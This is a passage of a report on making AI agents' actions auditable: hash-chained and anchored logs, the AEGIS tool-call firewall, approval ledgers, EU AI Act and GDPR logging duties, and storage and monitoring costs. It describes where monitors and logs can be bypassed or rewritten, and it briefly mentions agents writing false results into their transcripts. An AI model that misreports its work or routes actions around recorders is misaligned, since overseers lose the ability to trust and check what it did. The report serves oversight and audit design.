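The hash chain did not detect changes to the final record because no later record depended on it. The trees detected these changes in the test, where 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches. In a running system, up to 99 of the newest records would not yet be in a tree.

These results mostly confirm that the software implements the mathematics correctly. They don't cover how such a system might fail in practice, for example through a stolen key or an operator who deliberately delays anchoring.

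In the paper's test, plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event. The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, so it added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Most of the extra bytes came from the more detailed record format. About one event in 100 took roughly 30 milliseconds because the software signs an anchor at the end of each batch. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds an audit log into an operating system, reports only 0.73 microseconds for a hash-chained entry. Either figure is tiny next to the second or more that a language model often takes to respond, so the time hashing takes is a poor reason not to do it.

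Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices, so the actual cost could be quite different. If the system logged one event a second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to alter a record before it is anchored. Batches of ten would cut that to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

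The detailed format helped investigators more directly than the hashing did. In an artificial incident, a text search of plain logs for a safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Searching the detailed format by field returned only that match. The designers wrote both the incident and the searches, so real investigators might see a smaller benefit.

### AEGIS, a firewall that keeps a log

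A recorder can preserve evidence of a harmful action but can't stop it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes software that can do both. The software intercepts each tool call before the call runs, extracts all its text, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks, and applies the organisation's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it, or suspends the agent for up to five minutes while a person decides. It signs each record with the agent's own key and adds the record to a hash chain.

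AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries that looked like attacks because they contained the word "OR". The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. Yuan and colleagues drew the attacks from known techniques, which the patterns were written to catch, so the result is weak evidence of how well AEGIS would block new ones. At a bank whose agents take a million actions a day, a 1.2% false positive rate would interrupt about 12,000 harmless calls.

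*AEGIS* reports tests of the firewall but no attempt to tamper with the log. *Auditable Agents* nevertheless rates the log as signed, the highest of four integrity levels, above no protection, append-only and hash-chained. The two papers share two authors, so the rating isn't an independent assessment. The scale also has no level for outside anchoring, so a bank that held the signing keys could rewrite its log, sign it again and still qualify for the top level.

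### Recording approvals beside technical events

Both of those systems concentrate on what an agent does during a run. The design by Ojewale and colleagues covers the model's whole history, including who approved its training data and its release. It has three layers:

- **Capture:** small programs report events such as a training run or a changed setting, and staff enter approvals, waivers and formal statements through a separate tool.
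- **Store:** the system adds all of these to one hash-chained log.
- **Use:** an auditor checks the chain and filters the records by model, dataset or deployment.

A waiver, for example, includes its owner, reason, scope and any time limit. If a manager had let the bank release its lending agent before a test was complete, an auditor would find the waiver in the same timeline as the release.

The design also allows for suppliers that won't share their logs. A model's provider could publish a signed reference to a log entry, along with the model version and a few fingerprints. The bank's auditor could then confirm, without reading the provider's private data, that the bank's records and the provider's refer to the same model.

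Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small working version of their design. They describe its overhead as modest but give no measurements. The working version stores the log as a text file with a publicly known starting value, so anyone who can edit the file can recalculate the whole chain. The full design includes signatures and outside timestamps, which would address this. In the working version, whoever enters an approval also names its owner, and the paper describes no check that the two are the same person.

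No standard format has replaced these separate designs. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft specifies a hash-chained audit format for agents, with optional signatures. They criticise it for having no Merkle trees, outside anchoring or evaluation. An Internet-Draft is a working document, so a company that follows one may have to change its records later.

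### What has to be true besides "nobody changed it"

*Auditable Agents* rightly calls integrity foundational, because nobody can rely on the other evidence if someone may have altered it. Supporters of these systems argue that protected logs make agents accountable, but an unaltered log can still be useless. The bank's log can settle who was responsible for a refusal only if five things are true.

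| Condition | What hashing contributes | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the records | Reveals changes, if an outsider holds a fingerprint | Anchoring and separate storage |
| The records are complete | Reveals some deletions, but not events that nobody recorded | Recording in the operating system; a second log at the other end |
| They were true when written | Nothing | Receipts from the tools |
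| The person checking them is independent | Gives an outsider something to check | Copies held by a neutral party |
| Each act leads back to a principal | Nothing | Signed delegations and counted approvals |

Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder isn't meant to capture every action. If an action bypasses it, there is no record for the hash chain to protect. AEGIS has the same gap because it modifies the software libraries through which an agent calls its model, so a program that calls a tool directly bypasses it.

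The recorder could run on hardware that can prove to an outsider which software is running. This would make it harder for the bank to switch the recorder off unnoticed, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it for future work. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a different system, also called AEGIS, that records requests to the operating system and sends the evidence to a central checker. A program that bypasses the agent's libraries still has to open files through the operating system, so this system would record which file the program opened, but probably not which applicant's case the program was working on.

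Comparing two organisations' logs is simpler. If the credit bureau has billed the bank for 1,000 queries and the bank's log contains 990, ten are missing. This works only for actions that involve someone else, but those include payments, emails and most other actions that could harm an outsider.

Investigators can recover only a little once logs are gone. *Auditable Agents* reports on a method that hides a statistical signature in each agent's writing. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent names removed, it attributed only 21% to 25% correctly. The alternatives scored at most about 4%, but the method's accuracy in that test is still far too low to support an accusation.

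A hash chain protects a false record as well as a true one, including false results such as those some of OpenAI's agents put in their transcripts. Anchoring a record's hash with an outside party can at least show that the record existed by a certain time. A bank couldn't write an approval in September and pass it off as one from March, though it could still anchor a false record in March. A signed receipt from the tool is better evidence. If a credit bureau signs its reply, neither the agent nor the bank can change a score of 612 to 602 without invalidating the signature.

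Anyone can check a Merkle proof, but the bank decides which proofs and records to hand over. If the bank loses the log's contents, the anchor shows only that a log once existed. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a neutral party could run a shared log for several organisations. That party could also hold encrypted copies, with rules on who can open them and when. Publishing a root every minute gives a company little credibility unless someone compares the roots with the log.

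### Tying an act to a principal

A signature from the lending agent's key shows which software made a record, but not which principal the software was acting for. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a Chinese identity system that links each agent to a verified legal principal. Two public agencies each hold part of the link, which protects owners' privacy because identifying an owner requires legal orders against both. But knowing who owns an agent doesn't establish who told it to take a particular action, especially if the agent received the job from another company's agent.

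The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues stores the requesting agent's identity, the limits of the authority that agent passed on, and the fingerprint of the request in its own log. An auditor can follow these links from one organisation to the next. The team recommends a signed token for requests between organisations, so that one organisation's records alone can't establish authority the other never gave. It also recommends that a human approval carry a signature tied to the specific action, because a name typed into a form would not be enough.

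AEGIS records the agent that made each call and its session, but not the full chain of people and agents behind the call. According to *Auditable Agents*, tracing who caused an outcome when several agents are involved remains largely unsolved. Authorization tokens can show who had permission at the start, but not what each agent then did with it.

### One approval, two payments

A lost message can lead an agent to pay twice on one approval, just as a crash can. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The system issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation message gets lost. The agent treats the transfer as failed and requests it again. Because the old token is spent, the system issues a new one for the same approval, and the user pays $1,000 in total.

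Each token worked only once, so a rule against reusing tokens wouldn't detect the problem. An audit log that listed only tokens would show two properly authorised transfers, and a hash chain would preserve that misleading record. The log should include an identifier for the user's original decision, and that identifier should stay the same however many tokens the system issues.

Xu and colleagues store that decision in a permanent ledger with the exact action and the number of times the agent may carry it out. A payment then goes through four steps:

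1. The system looks for an existing entry for this action and this confirmation, and creates one only if there is none.
2. Before paying, it marks the entry as prepared and assigns a request number. If several copies of the agent try at once, only one succeeds.
3. It sends the payment with that number and marks the entry as committed when a matching receipt arrives.
4. If no receipt arrives, it tries again with the same number.

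The payment service must recognise a repeated number and return the earlier result instead of paying again. If it does, then

$$\text{payments made} \le \text{payments admitted} \le \text{uses issued} \le b,$$

where $b$ is the number of uses the person approved. If the service ignores the number, the ledger still limits how many payments the system admits but can't guarantee that only one goes through.

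Xu and colleagues ran 10,152 trials to see how often the problem arises. In each trial, an agent from one of three model families received an unclear result after a risky action. They report that the agents frequently repeated the request. Systems that tracked only tokens allowed the duplicates, while the ledger prevented them when the receiving service recognised repeated requests. A second version that kept the same information on a central server worked equally well, so the protection comes from keeping a record of the approval, not from a special kind of token.

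The guarantee has conditions that a bank would need to test. The software must recognise "$500" and "500.00 USD" as the same payment and treat a repeated confirmation prompt as part of the original decision. Nobody may restore the ledger from a backup that lacks the latest payments. When an agent passes a task to another agent, the system must deduct the second agent's uses from the same total. Otherwise, both agents could make the payment, each with a genuine approval.

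## What must be recorded, for how long, and at what cost

Researchers have proposed much more detailed records than any law requires. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule, because it makes organisations log what "high-risk" AI systems do. That category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the lending agent would almost certainly count as high-risk if the bank lent in the EU.

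The Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A bank that built its own lending agent would be both. If it bought the agent, the software company would be the provider and the bank the deployer.

### The duties in the AI Act

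| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can log events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people that the system is used in decisions about them |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale |
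| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |

*Article 12*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires logs to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. It gives little further detail about what a log should hold, so providers have to work out for themselves which events are relevant.

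The article sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, but not for any other use, such as lending. The biometric logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

Articles 19 and 26 both require logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, unless other laws provide otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* also includes special rules for financial institutions. They meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. They must keep the logs as part of the documentation that law already requires, so a bank can't determine its retention period from the AI Act alone.

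Article 72 requires providers to gather performance data "actively and systematically" (*Article 72*) and to follow a written monitoring plan. The Commission originally had until 2 February 2026 to adopt a binding template for that plan (Future of Life Institute, *Chapter IX*). A July 2026 amendment gives it until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance that includes a template.

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. It has at most 15 days, counted from when it learns of the incident or, in some cases, from when the deployer does. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

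The definition of serious incidents in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One refusal caused by a mixed-up payslip probably wouldn't qualify, but systematic discrimination against applicants of one religion could.

As with crash reports in the United States, the deadline depends on when someone finds out, so the rule does not shorten the time it takes to detect an incident. OpenAI took about 55 days to find the Medicare intrusion and another 29 to tell the Australian government. The AI Act would not have covered that model, which OpenAI ran only internally, but under a similar rule, only the 29-day delay in reporting would have been a breach.

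Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the second agent's halving of incomes counted as a serious incident, this rule would matter because engineers who experimented on the only copy of the faulty version could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

### New dates and an exemption

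The logging duties were due to apply to lending systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, according to National Law Review. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

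The start dates for Articles 72 and 73 are less clear. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, notes that the amendment left the Act's general application date unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* accordingly gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a lending system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Lenders therefore probably have nothing to report under Article 73 before then.

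Some systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a system is already in service when the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that launched its agent in November 2027 could therefore run it without these duties until it made such a change. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) It isn't clear whether replacing the agent's language model would count as a significant change. To rely on the exemption, the bank would need a record of every change it had made, which a bank without logging duties is likely to lack.

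The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing a standard for logging, ISO/IEC 24970. It became a Draft International Standard in 2025, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment on a text. Even after final publication, a bank that follows the standard would be presumed to comply with the Act only if the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard and cites it in the Official Journal.

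### The auditor's five questions

Suppose the bank's log records only what the wording of Article 12 requires. The table checks that log against the five questions about the declined loan.

| Question | What the Act requires for lending | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system see? | No specific duty to log inputs | Whether the payslip was the applicant's |
| Which version ran? | Logging of events relevant to a substantial modification | Which version handled her case, if the changes were smaller |
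| Which rule or threshold applied? | Nothing specific | Whether the minimum was 620 that day |
| Who authorised the action? | Assigning human oversight to competent people | Who let the agent refuse loans alone |
| Did a person intervene? | The same oversight duty, but no duty to log each review | Whether an employee looked at her case |

On a narrow reading of Article 12, the log could comply and still leave all five questions unanswered. Ojewale and colleagues read the article more broadly, as requiring logs that let regulators verify whether a system operated in line with its intended purpose and legal obligations. A regulator could hardly verify this for a lending agent without knowing the score and the minimum. The broad reading better fits the article's stated aim of traceability, but courts have not had a chance to choose between the two readings.

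Other parts of the Act fill some of the gaps. For example, the provider's technical documentation must describe the system, though it need not link each applicant to a version. Oversight is often the weakest part. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends recording the named reviewer, what that person may decide and what triggers an intervention.

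The six-month minimum is also short for lending. The second agent began halving incomes in March, and the bank didn't find out until September. If the bank had kept each log for only six months, it would have been deleting the records of the earliest wrongful refusals just as staff learned they needed them.

The rules also cover only logs under each company's control, but an agent's records are often split among several companies. Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A bank that built its own agent could use this agreement to require suppliers to disclose exact model versions and give notice of changes.

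### When a score is the decision

EU data protection law already gives the applicant rights of her own. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such a decision only in certain cases, for example if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

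In December 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that a credit bureau only calculates a score and the lender makes the decision. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which facts it had used and how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets.

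The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

Whether the score counts as a decision then depends on how strongly the lender relies on it. The German court that referred the case had found that too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases. The bank in the loan example refuses anyone below 620, so the bureau's score of 612 would very probably count as a decision. The agent's refusal would be a second decision, because nobody reviewed it.

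If employees can override the score, how often they do so would be the best evidence of whether they exercise independent judgement. If they had approved 2 of the last 1,000 applicants who scored below the minimum, it would be hard to argue that they did. The bank can produce that figure only if it records overrides.

### What the applicant can have explained

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

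The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

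The simple score used earlier gave 4 points for each $1,000 of income and 20 for each year at the current address. The applicant was 8 points short of 620. The bank could tell her that she would have passed with $2,000 more income or about five more months at her address. Unlike a list of main reasons, this answer does not depend on which average applicant the bank compares her with.

It's harder to give such an answer about a language model, because its response to a changed input may vary from run to run. The word "actually" also means that the bank has to explain the procedure it applied to her that afternoon. Today's version of the agent may not match that procedure, and a plausible account written afterwards may not either. The judgment doesn't prescribe a log format, but a bank without a record of the inputs, version and threshold would struggle to comply with it.

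Because of the mixed-up payslip, a full answer would reveal another applicant's income. The Court also held that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Meanwhile, the bank could tell her that the agent had used someone else's payslip, but not whose it was.

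Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output. It can apply even if an employee made the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already give the right. For a lender, it would matter mainly when a person has a real say in the decision, because Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply then.

### A lender's file in the United States

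US lenders have had a more specific record-keeping duty for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to keep a consumer's application for 25 months after telling her the outcome, along with the other recorded information it used to evaluate her, its notice of the decision and its statement of reasons. If the lender learns that it is under investigation, it must keep these records until the matter ends.

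Under the official commentary on the rule, a lender whose computerised system decides only from items that staff have entered can comply by keeping those items. For the declined loan, that would mean keeping the other applicant's payslip as the agent received it, so the error would still be in the file two years later.

A consumer who is refused credit is also entitled to specific reasons. The lender can't just tell her that she fell short of the qualifying score on its own scoring system.

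Regulation B covers inputs better than Article 12 does, and it gives the applicant four times as long to ask about them. But it was written long before AI agents existed and does not specifically require a record of a model's version, an agent's instructions or the authority under which the agent acted. A bank that combined Regulation B's required contents and retention period with the AI Act's automatic logging would have a better record than one that followed either alone.

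### The case against keeping everything

A complete archive of an agent's work would also be a large collection of private information. The lending agent's logs could hold payslips, bank statements, and details of relatives or employers who never applied for a loan. These records could be stolen, or staff could use them for purposes that applicants never expected. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, so the possibility of an audit can't justify storing every document forever.

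This is a good objection to indefinite storage, but not to keeping records at all. Someone who wants to challenge a bank's refusal needs her file, and a bank that deletes it, citing privacy, also protects itself from the challenge. Datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a baseline for deletion schedules, which is a sensible way to combine the two laws.

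*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, which are fingerprints that also depend on a secret key, and keeping any full text separately in an encrypted or access-controlled store. The key matters because short facts are easy to recover from ordinary hashes by guessing. If credit scores run from 300 to 850, there are only 551 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matched.

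A fingerprint alone can't explain a decision, so the bank has to keep the content for as long as someone may reasonably need an explanation. The keyed fingerprint may also remain personal data for as long as the bank can link it to an applicant. A hash can't replace a screenshot, because a reviewer needs the picture to see what the agent saw.

Restricting access reduces the risk while the content exists. Engineers looking for a slow connection need to see times and error codes but not payslips. The bank could require a case number and a second person's approval to open an applicant's documents, and log each time someone opens them.

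Fixed deletion dates limit how long the risk lasts. They need an exception for open complaints and investigations, or the bank could wait until the evidence is deleted. Deletion also has to cover the agent's memory. If the bank erases the warehouse worker's file, it should also delete the rule about overtime that the agent took from his employer's letter, or verify the rule against a source it will keep.

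### What AI providers keep

A bank that rents its model can't expect the provider to hold the missing records. Under terms published in 2025, OpenAI kept prompts and answers from business customers' software for up to 30 days by default, to check for abuse. Anthropic generally deleted such data within 30 days, but could keep it for up to two years if it was flagged as breaking its usage policy. Google kept prompts and answers from its Gemini programming interface for 55 days. Providers revise these terms often, so a bank has to check the contract in force.

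All three standard periods are well under six months, and providers keep even less data for customers with zero-retention terms. Short retention is reasonable for a provider, which has no need to store millions of people's payslips, but it means the bank's own harness must save whatever the bank will later have to explain.

Microsoft's 180-day default for Copilot's audit records would also fall just short of the Act's minimum, so a bank relying on those records would need to choose a longer retention period.

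### The cost of storage

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates storage at 512 bytes per event, a figure taken from the Agent Flight Recorder. At that size, a run with 1,000 events would produce about half a megabyte of records, and a million such runs a day about half a terabyte. In the paper's tests, records averaged 524 bytes, ranging from 421 for an observation to 711 for an action, so the estimate is sound for that design.

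These records contain identifiers and fingerprints, not the documents themselves. The table adds the full text at an assumed 20,000 bytes per event, then screenshots at the paper's estimate of hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per run.

| What the organisation keeps | One run of 1,000 events | A million runs a day | Total after 184 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.5 MB | 0.5 TB | 94 TB |
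| Records and full text | 20.5 MB | 20.5 TB | About 3,800 TB |
| Screenshots as well | Hundreds of MB to GBs | Hundreds of TB or more | Tens of thousands of TB or more |

Half a terabyte a day is enough to record a billion events. The bank in the threshold example takes a million actions a day, so its records would come to about half a gigabyte a day, or 94 gigabytes after six months, which would fit on a phone. Including full text would bring the six-month total to about 3.8 terabytes, which would cost about $75 a month to store at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Keeping everything for Regulation B's 25 months would cost about $310 a month.

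Srikumar and Nguyen argue that retaining and processing logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for a bank, but they give no figures for either cost. On these assumptions, storing text is cheap for a bank of this size, although making it searchable, securing it and paying someone to read it would cost more. Their argument is stronger for a company with a thousand times as many events, or for agents that work from screenshots. A company using such agents could save only the relevant part of each screen, or only what changed since the previous screenshot.

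Like the hashing described earlier, making these records adds little delay. In the paper's tests, the slowest of the eight kinds of record, the one for summaries, took a median of 81.6 microseconds, so 1,000 records would add less than a tenth of a second to a run. Checks that use a language model add much more delay because each needs another model call.

### The cost of real-time checks

Srikumar and Nguyen report that the two-stage check described earlier cut the extra computation for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers from 23% to about 1%. A bank that spent $1 million a year on running its models would pay about $10,000 for such checks instead of $230,000. Articles about monitoring often warn that real-time classifiers add over 20% to the cost of running a model, and Srikumar and Nguyen repeat this figure for Anthropic's classifiers, but it is out of date for that system.

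The saving depends on how few requests need the second stage. If the light check costs a share $c_1$ of the model's own computation, and the thorough check costs $c_2$ and runs on a fraction $f$ of requests, then

$$\text{extra cost} = c_1 + f\,c_2.$$

As an invented example, if the light check costs 0.5% and the thorough check, run only on flagged requests, costs 25%, the total cost is 1% when the light check flags 2% of requests and 5.5% when it flags 20%. A bank therefore can't assume it would pay 1%, because its requests might be flagged more often than Anthropic's usual traffic.

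The classifiers also check for less than a bank needs. They would find no policy violation in a polite, well-written refusal based on someone else's payslip. To catch this mistake, a monitor would have to compare the names on the payslip and the application. Ordinary software could do this for almost nothing if the harness passed it both names. A second language model that reread every document would cost far more than 1%.

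Reviewers' wages would usually cost more than storage. At an assumed $40 an hour, the ten people who review the bank's alerts at the higher threshold would cost $3,200 per eight-hour day. That is more than ten times the bank's monthly bill for storing 25 months of full text.
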